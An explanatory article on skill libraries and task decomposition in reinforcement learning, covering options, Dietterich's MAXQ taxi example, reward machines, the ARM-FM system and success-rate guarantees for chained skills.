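# Skill decomposition and skill libraries for open-ended reinforcement-learning agents

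## What a skill is and what a library of skills contains

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This works well when rewards come soon and often, but badly in large game worlds such as Minecraft, where a goal may be thousands of actions away and nothing along the way signals progress. Designers therefore split long tasks into skills. A skill is a behaviour with a stated goal, such as collecting wood, that can be reused as a step in many longer tasks. A skill library is a stored set of skills, along with any information its makers recorded about when to use each one. A selector (a learned policy, a planner, a program or a language model) picks the next skill from the library.

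Researchers use the word "skill" in at least five senses, according to *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026). In most game-playing systems a skill is a trained policy, while agents built on language models store their skills as code or text.

### States, actions and rewards

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the standard framework. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes the state of the world, sₜ, and chooses an action, aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, rₜ₊₁, and faces a new state, sₜ₊₁. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

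V^π(s) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … ], starting from state s and following π.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses γ = 0.99 for its baseline agents. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. An agent seldom reaches such a distant reward, and when it does, discounting leaves very little credit for the early actions that made the reward possible.

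Most of the systems that train neural networks on these games use proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and shifts the action probabilities accordingly, with a limit on how far one update can move them. It can only strengthen behaviour that the policy has already produced, so it gets no learning signal from a reward that no run has reached.

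### Open-ended worlds

Matthews and colleagues describe open-ended learning as learning "in a perpetual and unguided manner". In practice, this means a skill library has no fixed list of tasks to serve, so its skills have to be useful for tasks that nobody has written down yet. The test environments, among which four games recur, meet this description only in part, since their designers need some list of achievements to keep score.

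Minecraft is a 3D game in which the player gathers resources, crafts tools and fends off monsters in randomly generated terrain that the player can reshape. Researchers connect agents to it through interfaces such as Malmo and MineRL, but the game runs slowly.

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and escape. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for agents that has 93 actions. Successful expert games usually last tens of thousands of turns.

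*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified 2D game similar to Minecraft with 17 actions and a new 64-by-64 map in every episode. The agent receives one point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in an episode, with small adjustments for health lost and regained.

Craftax extends Crafter to nine floors with NetHack-like dungeons, 43 actions and 19 kinds of creature, and comes with Craftax-Classic, a fast rewrite of the original Crafter. Its achievements are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, depending on difficulty, for a total of 226. Matthews and colleagues write that there are 65 achievements, but their full list has 67, and the points add up to 226 only when all 67 are counted.

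Environment speed limits which experiments a small laboratory can run. On a single machine, Matthews and colleagues measured about 267,000 steps per second in Craftax, 5,600 in NetHack, 1,600 in Crafter and 133 in Minecraft. They used random actions in Minecraft because they could not get a learning agent to run there. At those rates, a billion steps take about an hour in Craftax and nearly three months in Minecraft.

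### Making a stone pickaxe

One small task from Craftax contains all the parts of the problem. To make a stone pickaxe, the agent must:

1. collect wood from trees;
2. place a crafting table, which uses up wood;
3. make a wood pickaxe near the table, which uses up more wood;
4. mine stone, which requires the wood pickaxe;
5. make the stone pickaxe near a table, from wood and stone.

An action has no effect if its requirements are not met, so an agent that tries step 5 too early loses a turn and learns nothing about what was missing.

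If the only reward comes at step 5, an untrained agent will almost never reach it. Hafner ran an agent that chose its actions at random in Crafter, where the same chain applies, and measured the share of episodes in which it reached each achievement. It collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4% and made a wood pickaxe in 0.3%. It collected stone in 0.0% and made a stone pickaxe in 0.0%. A policy at the start of training behaves much like this random agent, so PPO would have practically no rewarded episodes to learn from.

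Rewarding each milestone helps. Hafner also trained PPO for a million steps on Crafter's normal reward. Over all of training, the agent collected wood in 83.0% of episodes, placed a table in 66.1%, made a wood pickaxe in 21.1%, mined stone in 3.0% and made a stone pickaxe in 0.0%. Each step depends on the one before, so dividing each figure by the previous one shows where the agent got stuck. It went on from wood to table in about 80% of cases, from table to wood pickaxe in 32%, and from wood pickaxe to stone in 14%.

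Agents get further with a thousand times more experience. Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory on Craftax-Classic for a billion steps, and it reliably reached every achievement except collecting diamonds and eating a grown plant. So an agent with no separate skills can learn to make a stone pickaxe if each milestone is rewarded. In the full Craftax, the same kind of agent learned most of the basic achievements and some of the intermediate ones but made no progress on the harder categories, and training for ten billion steps barely improved on one billion. The case for splitting tasks into skills therefore depends on the longer chains of steps that these harder achievements require.

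### Options: the formal version of a skill

Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, is the set of states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs.
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is opening a door. The option may start wherever a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. For the last step of the pickaxe chain, the set I contains the states in which the agent holds wood and stone and stands near a table. Those requirements are the skill's precondition. Mining stone is one of its prerequisites, the skills the agent must complete to make the precondition true.

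A selector is a policy over options. It picks an option that is available in the current state, lets it run until it stops, and then picks again from the resulting state. A single action also counts as an option, one that always lasts one step, so a selector can mix skills with ordinary actions. The hand-off between two skills fails if the first ends in a state outside the second's initiation set, because the second then cannot start. For example, an agent that has used its last wood on a sword cannot make a pickaxe, however much stone it mines.

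### Completion test, skill reward and task reward

An option may stop for reasons other than success. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger stops when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight. They also allow timeouts, which require the stopping rule, β, to depend on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state. β therefore doesn't distinguish between success, failure and giving up.

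The completion test determines from the state whether the skill has succeeded. For the last step of the chain, the test is whether a stone pickaxe is in the inventory.

The skill reward is the number used to train the skill's policy. Sutton and colleagues treat it separately from the stopping condition. In their example of a building with several rooms, the option "go to this hallway" ends at either exit of the room, but the reward is +1 at the target hallway and 0 at the other exit. A skill reward can also be given for partial progress, but this risks reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward as written while failing at what the reward was meant to measure.

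The task reward represents what the designer wants the agent to do overall. In Craftax it is the sum of the achievement points, minus 0.1 for each point of health lost and plus 0.1 for each point recovered. An agent can pass the completion test for mining stone and collect the full skill reward even if a zombie has nearly killed it, because the damage lowers only the task reward. Designers also have to guess at a good task reward. When Matthews and colleagues first gave every achievement one point, their agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out of them, so the designers gave harder achievements more points.

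### What an entry in the library looks like

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) both use the stone pickaxe as an example, which makes their skill libraries easy to compare. In both systems, a language model writes the library entries and PPO trains the behaviour.

| | SCALAR | CODE-SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | 2 wood, 3 stone, table nearby | 1 wood, 1 stone, table nearby |
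| Completion test | pickaxe of stone level or better | stone pickaxe in the inventory |
| Skill reward | rise in pickaxe level, plus a small bonus for moving towards a table | 1 when the completion test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Prerequisites | a planner derives them from what other skills produce | the entry names them: mine wood, mine stone, craft a table |
| What acts | one policy per skill | one goal-conditioned policy for all skills |

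A goal-conditioned policy is a single network that performs many skills and receives a signal at each step indicating which skill to perform. The two preconditions give different quantities. Both are examples of what a language model might write, not statements of the game's rules, and Zabounidis and colleagues call such entries hypotheses.

The reward row shows that a skill's reward can differ from its completion test even in a few lines of code. SCALAR's example gives one point for each level that the pickaxe rises, so an agent that started with no pickaxe would earn a point for making a wooden one, even though the completion test would still fail. The reward is therefore sound only when combined with the precondition that the agent already has a wood pickaxe, which the order of the chain ensures.

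### What chaining costs

Splitting a task into skills makes each part learnable, but the skills then have to succeed one after another. If each of n skills succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of ten skills succeeds about 60% of the time if each skill succeeds 95% of the time, and about 11% of the time if each succeeds 80% of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each skill has to succeed about 99% of the time.

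Assuming that skills succeed or fail independently can make the estimated success rate of a chain too low or too high. A selector that detects a failure can try again, which raises the success rate. If every skill gets one second attempt and a failed attempt does no damage, 80% per skill becomes 96%, and the success rate of the ten-skill chain rises from 11% to about 66%. The rate falls when one skill leaves the agent in a bad state for the next. For example, a wood-collecting skill may pass its completion test every time and still leave the agent at night, far from the table and short of food, where the next skill does much worse than it did in training. A chain's success therefore depends on each skill's success rate from the states that the previous skill leaves behind, which testing the skill in isolation does not measure.

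### Four questions about any design

Systems that split tasks into skills differ mainly in their answers to four questions.

1. **Who defines the skills?** A person can write the list, a formal description of the task can imply it, or a language model can propose it. In an open-ended world, whoever does it must also decide when to add more.
2. **Who writes the completion test and the skill reward?** The author may be the same for both or different. A wrong test is costly because the selector relies on it to know when to move on.
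3. **Who selects the next skill?** A planner needs accurate preconditions, whereas a learned selector can discover from experience which skills work where, at the price of more training.
4. **Are the skills trained alone or together?** When a skill trains alone, its reward ends when it does, so a stone-mining skill has no reason to finish anywhere near the table. Training together lets the rewards of later skills flow back to earlier ones, and it can aim at hierarchical optimality (the whole is the best that the given split allows) where separate training aims at recursive optimality (each skill is the best for its own reward, given the skills below it, whatever comes after).

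## MAXQ and the taxi: subtasks solved without regard to what follows

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) examines the drawback of training each skill alone and why a designer might accept it. In MAXQ, the method it presents, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, Dietterich's word for skills, and the agent learns a policy for each. Dietterich illustrates the drawback with shopping. The best way to buy milk is to go to the nearest store, but a shopper who also needs film may do better at a more distant store that sells both.

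### The taxi and its subtasks

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four named squares, R, G, B and Y. In each episode, a passenger waits at one of these squares and wants to go to one of them. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, and it can pick up or put down the passenger. It loses one point for every action and 10 for an illegal pickup or putdown. A delivery earns 20 points and ends the episode. There are 500 states: 25 taxi positions, times five passenger locations (the four named squares and the taxi), times four destinations.

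The programmer defines four subtasks:

| Subtask | Goal | Allowed child actions |
|---|---|---|
| Root | passenger delivered | Get, Put |
| Get | passenger in the taxi | Navigate to the passenger, Pickup |
| Put | passenger at the destination | Navigate to the destination, Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | taxi at square t | North, South, East, West |

These calls form a graph without loops, since no subtask may call itself, even indirectly. Get and Put both call Navigate, so the agent has to learn only once how to drive to each named square.

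Formally, each subtask i is a triple ⟨Tᵢ, Aᵢ, R̃ᵢ⟩:

- Tᵢ, the termination predicate, divides the states into active states, where the subtask may run, and terminal states, where it stops.
- Aᵢ is the set of child actions, which can be single actions of the taxi (primitive actions) or other subtasks.
- R̃ᵢ, the pseudo-reward, gives each terminal state a number for how desirable it is to end there.

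A subtask together with its learned policy is an option that can start in any active state and always stops in a terminal state. Subtasks run like subroutines, with a child keeping control until it terminates and then returning control to its parent. If a subtask higher up terminates first, all subtasks below it stop immediately.

The termination predicate covers failures as well as successes, so Dietterich adds a goal predicate as the completion test. In his experiments, terminal states that meet the goal have a pseudo-reward of 0, and all others have a fixed penalty such as −100. The skill reward is the ordinary reward the agent collects while the subtask runs, plus the pseudo-reward at the end.

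The pseudo-reward affects only learning inside its own subtask. As Jonsson and Gómez (2016) explain in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, the algorithm keeps two value estimates for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and determines the subtask's policy. The other leaves it out and goes to the parent as the reward for calling the subtask. With a single estimate, the parent would count a pseudo-reward of −100 as reward the taxi had actually lost.

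### How the values add up

MAXQ splits the value of calling a child into what happens during the call and what happens afterwards:

Q(i, s, j) = V(j, s) + C(i, s, j)

- Q(i, s, j) is the expected total reward, within subtask i, of calling child j in state s and then following the current policies until i ends.
- V(j, s) is the expected reward while j itself runs. For a primitive action, it is the expected immediate reward.
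- C(i, s, j), the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of j to the end of i. If the task uses discounting, C is discounted back to the moment when j began.

A subtask's value equals the Q-value of the child its policy calls, so the agent can apply the formula again at each level of the graph.

Dietterich works through a state in which the passenger is at R and wants to go to B, and the taxi is one square south of R. The best plan takes one move, a pickup, seven moves and a putdown. These ten actions cost 10 points and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ gets the same number from the bottom of the graph upwards:

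| Subtask i | Child j | V(j, s) | C(i, s, j) | Q(i, s, j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate(R) | North | −1 | 0: the taxi has arrived | −1 |
| Get | Navigate(R) | −1 | −1: the pickup remains | −2 |
| Root | Get | −2 | 12: eight actions, then +20 | 10 |

The Q in each row becomes the V in the next. A different destination would change only the 12, because the values for Navigate and Get do not depend on the destination. The completion function for Get includes the pickup but not the drive to B, since it counts nothing after Get ends. Later events therefore do not affect a subtask's policy unless the programmer writes them into its pseudo-reward.

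### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A hierarchy rules out some policies. For example, the taxi cannot attempt a pickup during Navigate, and a parent subtask has to let each child run until it terminates. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest expected total reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. The hierarchy may exclude the best policy overall.

Recursive optimality is weaker. It requires each subtask's policy to be optimal for a smaller decision problem, made up of:

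- the subtask's active states;
- its allowed child actions;
- the state changes that result when its children follow their own learned policies;
- the ordinary reward plus the subtask's pseudo-reward.

The learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, is a variant of Q-learning. Ordinary ("flat") Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and action. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimated value available in the next state. MAXQ-Q applies the same idea to the completion function. When child j has run for N steps and ended in state s′, the basic update, as Dietterich gives it in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, is:

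C(i, s, j) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, j) + α γᴺ max over a′ of [ V(a′, s′) + C(i, s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate and a′ ranges over the children that subtask i could call next. The agent can learn all subtasks at the same time, without waiting for the lower ones to converge.

Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges, with probability 1, to the one recursively optimal policy that fits the given graph, pseudo-rewards and tie-breaking order. The proof has four conditions:

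- Either the task uses a discount factor below 1, or it runs in episodes and every deterministic policy has some chance of reaching the end from every state.
- The learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The agent tries every action infinitely often in any state that it keeps visiting, gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimated values, and breaks ties in a fixed order.
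- The value estimates stay within bounds.

The fixed order matters because two policies for a child subtask can earn the same reward but end in different states, leaving the parent with different problems to solve. Without the fixed order, there could be several recursively optimal policies, some with higher value than others.

The proof also assumes that the agent observes the complete state and stores its values in tables. Agents in Minecraft or NetHack see only part of the world and usually rely on neural networks, so the proof does not apply to them.

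### A room with two doors

In the taxi problem, the two kinds of optimality coincide. For a given passenger and destination, Get can end successfully in only one state, with the passenger in the taxi at the square where the passenger was waiting. Dietterich notes that the two differ only when a subtask has more than one possible end state, and he illustrates this with a small maze.

A robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1. The wall between the rooms has an upper and a lower door. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and another, GotoGoal, then moves it to the goal. The goal is two moves from Exit's upper end state and six from its lower one, so these states have values of −2 and −6.

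Suppose the robot stands four moves from the upper exit and two from the lower one. With a pseudo-reward of 0 at both, the upper route is worth −4 in Exit and the lower −2, so the robot learns to leave by the lower exit. It then needs eight moves in total instead of the six it would need through the upper exit. The same mistake occurs wherever the lower exit is nearer by one to three moves. The policy is still recursively optimal, since each subtask's policy is optimal for its own reward, but it is not hierarchically optimal.

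Setting the pseudo-rewards to the true values of the exits, −2 and −6, fixes this. Within Exit, the upper route is then worth −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot takes the upper door. Only the difference between the two pseudo-rewards matters here, so 0 and −4 would work equally well.

To choose these numbers, the programmer has to know what each end state is worth if the agent acts optimally from then on. In this maze the programmer can work that out by counting a few squares, but in a long task it requires knowing much of the solution the agent is supposed to learn.

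The correct pseudo-rewards also depend on where the goal is. Suppose the goal moves so that the two exits swap values, and the robot is five moves from the upper exit and three from the lower one. The old pseudo-rewards still send it through the upper exit, for a total of 11 moves, whereas pseudo-rewards of 0 would send it through the lower exit, for a total of five. Tuning a subtask's pseudo-rewards for one task can therefore make it perform worse on another task than setting them to 0.

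An algorithm can also learn the pseudo-rewards. As Dietterich recounts, Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that it can start with guesses, solve the task, replace the guesses with the values found, and repeat until the result is hierarchically optimal. This requires solving the whole problem several times and isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy. SCALAR also passes later rewards back to earlier skills. A simpler option in MAXQ is to give the parent task a few copies of a subtask, each with different pseudo-rewards, and let it learn which copy to call.

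Mistakes in the termination and goal predicates can be worse than a poor choice of door. Suppose the robot in the maze can also move west, and the programmer defines success in the right room's subtask as reaching the goal or leaving the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room. Exit then sends it through a door again, and the cycle repeats forever.

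Dietterich had to avoid a similar error in a larger maze of hallways and intersections. The subtask for leaving a hallway had to require the agent to reach a different intersection from the one it came from, because otherwise the easiest way to succeed was to take one step back. This is reward hacking, and isolating the subtasks makes it more likely. Ron Parr, who designed that maze, used a method in which rewards from the whole task reach every part of the hierarchy. With that method, a step back earns nothing because it brings the agent no closer to the final goal.

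### Why Dietterich accepted the weaker standard

Dietterich acknowledged that recursively optimal policies can be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones. He accepted them because a subtask learned without regard to its context is reusable and needs less information. With pseudo-rewards of 0, Exit needs only the robot's position, and the same policy gets the robot out of the room wherever the goal is, although sometimes by the wrong door. A hierarchically optimal Exit also needs the goal's position, because the best door depends on it. In general, a hierarchically optimal subtask may need every state variable.

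Leaving out the variables that a subtask does not need is called state abstraction. In the taxi problem it has a large effect on how many values the agent must learn:

| Values stored for | Using the full state | With state abstraction | Why fewer are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| the six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 | a move always costs 1; Pickup and Putdown depend only on whether they are legal |
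| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 | only the taxi's square and the target matter |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 | the destination is irrelevant |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 | where the passenger came from is irrelevant |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 | Get always ends at the passenger's square, and Put always ends the task |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

Flat Q-learning needs 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in 500 states. The hierarchy alone needs more than four times as many, but adding state abstraction cuts the total to just over a fifth of the flat count. Dietterich identified five conditions under which leaving out variables keeps the values exact, and he proved that MAXQ-Q still converges under them if the agent's exploration ignores the same variables.

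Some of the savings at Root, Get and Put require a task without discounting. The taxi always finishes Get at the passenger's square, but the number of steps it takes depends on where it started. With discounting, a longer trip discounts later rewards more, so the value of what follows Get depends on the starting square. Discounted tasks, such as Craftax with its designers' settings, lose these savings.

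Abstraction also fails when a reward inside a subtask depends on a variable the subtask should ignore. Dietterich's example is a taxi with a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. The fuel level should not affect the route to a given square, only the decision at Root whether to refuel first. But the taxi runs out of fuel while driving, so the penalty arrives during Navigate, which cannot predict it unless its state includes the fuel level. Dietterich has the programmer assign the penalty to Root by hand. The health term in Craftax's task reward creates the same difficulty.

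According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), designers can also recover hierarchical optimality selectively by giving a subtask the relevant features of the state as parameters. In the two-door maze, an Exit subtask would take the goal's position as a parameter and use pseudo-rewards that depend on it. This requires more learning, because each value of the parameter in effect creates a separate subtask.

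### Learning speed against flat Q-learning

Dietterich compared MAXQ-Q with flat Q-learning on three tasks, including a harder taxi problem in which each move went sideways 20% of the time and the passenger had a 30% chance of choosing a new destination just after setting off. On this problem, averaged over 100 runs, MAXQ-Q with state abstraction reached the best performance that the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 actions. Flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. Without state abstraction, MAXQ-Q was slower than flat Q-learning.

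Flat Q-learning then outperformed the best policy the hierarchy allowed. When the passenger changes destination, a taxi that follows the hierarchy responds slowly because it is committed to its current subtask. Dietterich removed this limit by gradually shortening the time before control returned to Root, until the agent made a new choice at every step. Performance dropped briefly because the agent entered states where it had not yet learned good values, then recovered and reached the optimum.

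The results were similar in Leslie Kaelbling's 10-by-10 maze, which has a random start and goal in each episode. With state abstraction, MAXQ-Q learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning, but it learned much more slowly without it. Choosing again at every step shortened the route by about one move on average, but flat Q-learning eventually found routes about one move shorter still.

In Parr's hallway maze, MAXQ-Q learned about ten times as fast as flat Q-learning even though almost no state abstraction was possible. It stored 52,043 values, while flat Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. Since state abstraction can't explain the gain, it most likely came from the hierarchy's limits on what the agent could try. This comparison is less controlled than the other two, because the learners explored in different ways and Dietterich chose MAXQ-Q's starting values carefully. He could not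 tell whether MAXQ-Q had reached a recursively optimal policy.

The taxi results are good evidence that state abstraction speeds up learning, but they cannot show how much reward an agent can lose by settling for recursive optimality, because in the taxi problem it loses none. A skill for collecting wood in Minecraft is more like Exit than like the taxi's subtasks, since it can succeed in many different places.

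The comparisons also count only the agent's actions, not the programmer's work. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), the hierarchy, the termination conditions, the pseudo-rewards and the choice of relevant variables still come from outside the agent, which does not revise them over its lifetime. Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of this work, as had happened with belief networks, probabilistic models whose structure experts first drew by hand and algorithms later learned from data.

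## Reward machines and success guarantees: skills taken from a formal description of the task

In MAXQ, a programmer writes each subtask by hand, with its own termination rule and pseudo-reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) instead derives the skills from a formal description of the whole task. The paper argues that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

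### The stone pickaxe as a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with a rule for moving between them. In its simpler form it has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is the set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is the set of terminal states, where the task ends.
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, depending on the current one and on which events have just occurred.
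- δᵣ gives the reward for the step, depending on the same two things.

A separate piece of code, the labelling function, checks after every step of the game which events occurred. For the stone pickaxe in Craftax, the machine could look like this:

| Machine state | Stage | Event that ends the stage | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | collect wood | enough wood for the table and both pickaxes | u₁ | 0 |
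| u₁ | place a table | table placed | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | make a wood pickaxe | wood pickaxe in the inventory | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ | mine stone | stone in the inventory | u₄ | 0 |
| u₄ | make the stone pickaxe | stone pickaxe in the inventory | done | 1 |

Each row defines a skill, which is complete when the row's event occurs. No other event gives a reward or changes the machine's state, except that the agent's death moves it to a second terminal state, "failed". Some definitions of reward machines also distinguish success from failure. The one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, has an accepting state and a rejecting state.

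The machine records past events, whose effects may no longer hold. If the agent uses up its wood during u₃, the machine still moves on to u₄ when the agent mines stone. A careful author would add a transition back to an earlier state when the agent loses its wood.

Reward machines can also branch and loop. If the agent had gathered only enough wood for the table and the first pickaxe, it would then need more wood and some stone, in either order. Two parallel routes through the machine would allow both orders, which a fixed list of steps cannot do. However, a machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit, so it cannot give a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place.

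### One policy per machine state

The best action often depends on the stage as well as on the game state. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, an agent fetches coffee and delivers it to an office, and the right move from a given square depends on whether it already has the coffee. Their original method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), therefore trains a separate policy for each machine state. After the agent takes action a in game state s and arrives in s′, QRM updates the value estimate for machine state u as follows:

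Q(u, s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(u, s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(u′, s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward the machine would give for this step if it were in state u, and u′ is the state it would move to. The machine's state does not affect how the game responds, so the agent can calculate r and u′ for every u and update all five policies from a single step.

If the agent happens to chop enough wood while looking for stone in u₃, that step does not advance its current stage, but the wood-collecting policy learns from it because it would have completed u₀. The reverse seldom happens in this task because an agent without a pickaxe cannot mine stone. Its early experience therefore contains no successes for u₃. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that sharing experience helps little when an agent cannot reach one stage's goal while pursuing another's.

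The term Q(u′, s′, a′) carries the value of later stages back into earlier ones. Training therefore favors a wood-collecting policy that finishes near a good place for the table, whereas a MAXQ subtask with a pseudo-reward of 0 provides no such incentive. The method converges to the best policy for the whole task if values are stored in tables and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee is stronger than recursive or hierarchical optimality. But in the pickaxe machine above, only the last stage gives a reward, so the agent must reach that reward at least once before there is any value to carry back.

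Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a method that turns each transition of the reward machine into an option. Each option earns a bonus for causing its own transition, so it gets a learning signal as soon as it completes its stage. But, as in MAXQ, its training doesn't account for anything that happens after the transition.

Two experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show when this matters. When the robot had to run back and forth between two points, it completed about nine laps per episode with shared experience and about six with options, because each option ran at full speed to its point and overshot. When the robot had to pass four checkpoints to reach a distant point, with no turns, options did best, getting there in under 90 steps. Shared experience took about 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable.

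Both methods did far better than ordinary Q-learning on ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like gridworld, but they need more computation because each step triggers many updates. Training on all ten tasks took about 49 minutes with shared experience and 62 with options, compared with 1.3 minutes for ordinary Q-learning. A designer can also use the reward machine to generate intermediate rewards through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

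### ARM-FM: a language model writes the machine

Using a reward machine requires writing both the machine and the code that detects its events. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this, OpenAI's GPT-4o in most experiments. Given a text description of the task and an image of the environment, the model writes the machine, a short Python function to detect each event, and a plain-English instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

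A second model, the critic, then reviews the draft. Its instructions are to look for missing events, unreachable states, setbacks that carry no penalty and rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model revises the draft, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. A person can take over from the critic in any round, and this happened in three of the seven groups of tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list:

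- In one task with a locked door, the machine made no allowance for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. This is the same kind of gap as the lost wood in the pickaxe example.
- In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the rewards led the agent to grasp the object without moving it to the target, until a person rescaled them.

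ARM-FM trains one goal-conditioned policy for all machine states, rather than a separate policy for each. An embedding model converts each state's instruction into a list of numbers, which the policy receives along with its observation. Similar instructions get similar numbers, so learning to pick up a red key can help the policy pick up a blue one, even if the two instructions come from different machines.

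The agent trains on the environment's reward plus the reward from the reward machine. On three long tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds, agents with a reward machine reached nearly full reward, while the same learning algorithm alone, the algorithm with a curiosity bonus, and a language model acting directly all made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. PPO with a reward machine consistently completed the sequence within 10 million steps, while PPO rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. Hafner's Crafter results had already shown that milestone rewards help. The new finding is that a language model could supply the milestones for this task without human correction, though the experiment did not compare them with milestones written by a person.

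To test sharing between tasks, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a gridworld that generates tasks automatically. Performance held up at ten tasks only when the agent had both the machine's rewards and the embedded instructions. They also showed an agent solving a new task without further training, although the task's subgoals were close to ones the agent had already practised.

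The checks on the machines themselves are weaker. For 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, another language model judged whether the machines and code were correct. Larger models scored better, but the judge can make mistakes too. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also prove that adding a machine's rewards leaves the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine earns a positive total and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the first condition, but the Meta-World machine printed in their appendix does not. Approaching the object earns 0.20, grasping it earns 0.40 and dropping it loses 0.40, so each round of approaching, grasping and dropping earns 0.20. Eight rounds earn 1.60, more than the 1.50 for success. They do not report an agent exploiting this loop, but a few lines of code could have found it. In the printed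 Craftium machine, the reward lines for stone, iron and diamond do not match the transitions, perhaps because of a misprint, so as written it would give rewards only for wood.

### A success rate for the whole chain

A reward machine specifies what the agent should do but doesn't estimate how often it will succeed. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives each skill a required success probability. It defines a skill by its entry states, exit states, time limit and policy. A skill meets its requirement p if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. One skill may follow another only if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second.

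Suppose a chain has five skills, each with a requirement of 98%. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is the probability that the first skill succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. The second skill's factor is an average of its success rate over the states in which the first skill may end. If the rate is at least 98% in every one of those states, the average is at least 98% too, however often each state comes up. The same holds for the remaining skills, so:

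P(all five succeed) ≥ 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

The five skills together therefore succeed at least 90% of the time. The pⁿ formula for chains no longer requires the skills to succeed or fail independently, because p is now each skill's minimum success rate over its entry states instead of its average.

Neary and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse. Given a target success rate for the whole task, a planner works out which skills to use and how reliable each must be, and revises the plan if a skill falls short. They tested this in a maze of rooms, some containing lava, with a target of 95%. The first plan took the shortest route and required the skill for one lava room to succeed 97% of the time. That skill reached only 88% after its allotted training, so the planner switched to a longer route through five other skills at 99% each, which gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. Training took under 2 million steps,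 compared with about 30 million for a single policy trained on the whole maze. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because their method received the entry and exit states in advance.

### Why the entry-state condition is hard to meet

The bound fails if a skill reaches 98% only on average over its test runs. Suppose a stone-mining skill succeeds 99.5% of the time by day and 50% at night. If 3% of its test runs start at night, it scores 98%. But if the skill before it ends at night in 30% of runs, stone mining succeeds only about 85% of the time. A chain of stone mining and four other skills that each succeed 98% of the time then succeeds about 78% of the time instead of 90%.

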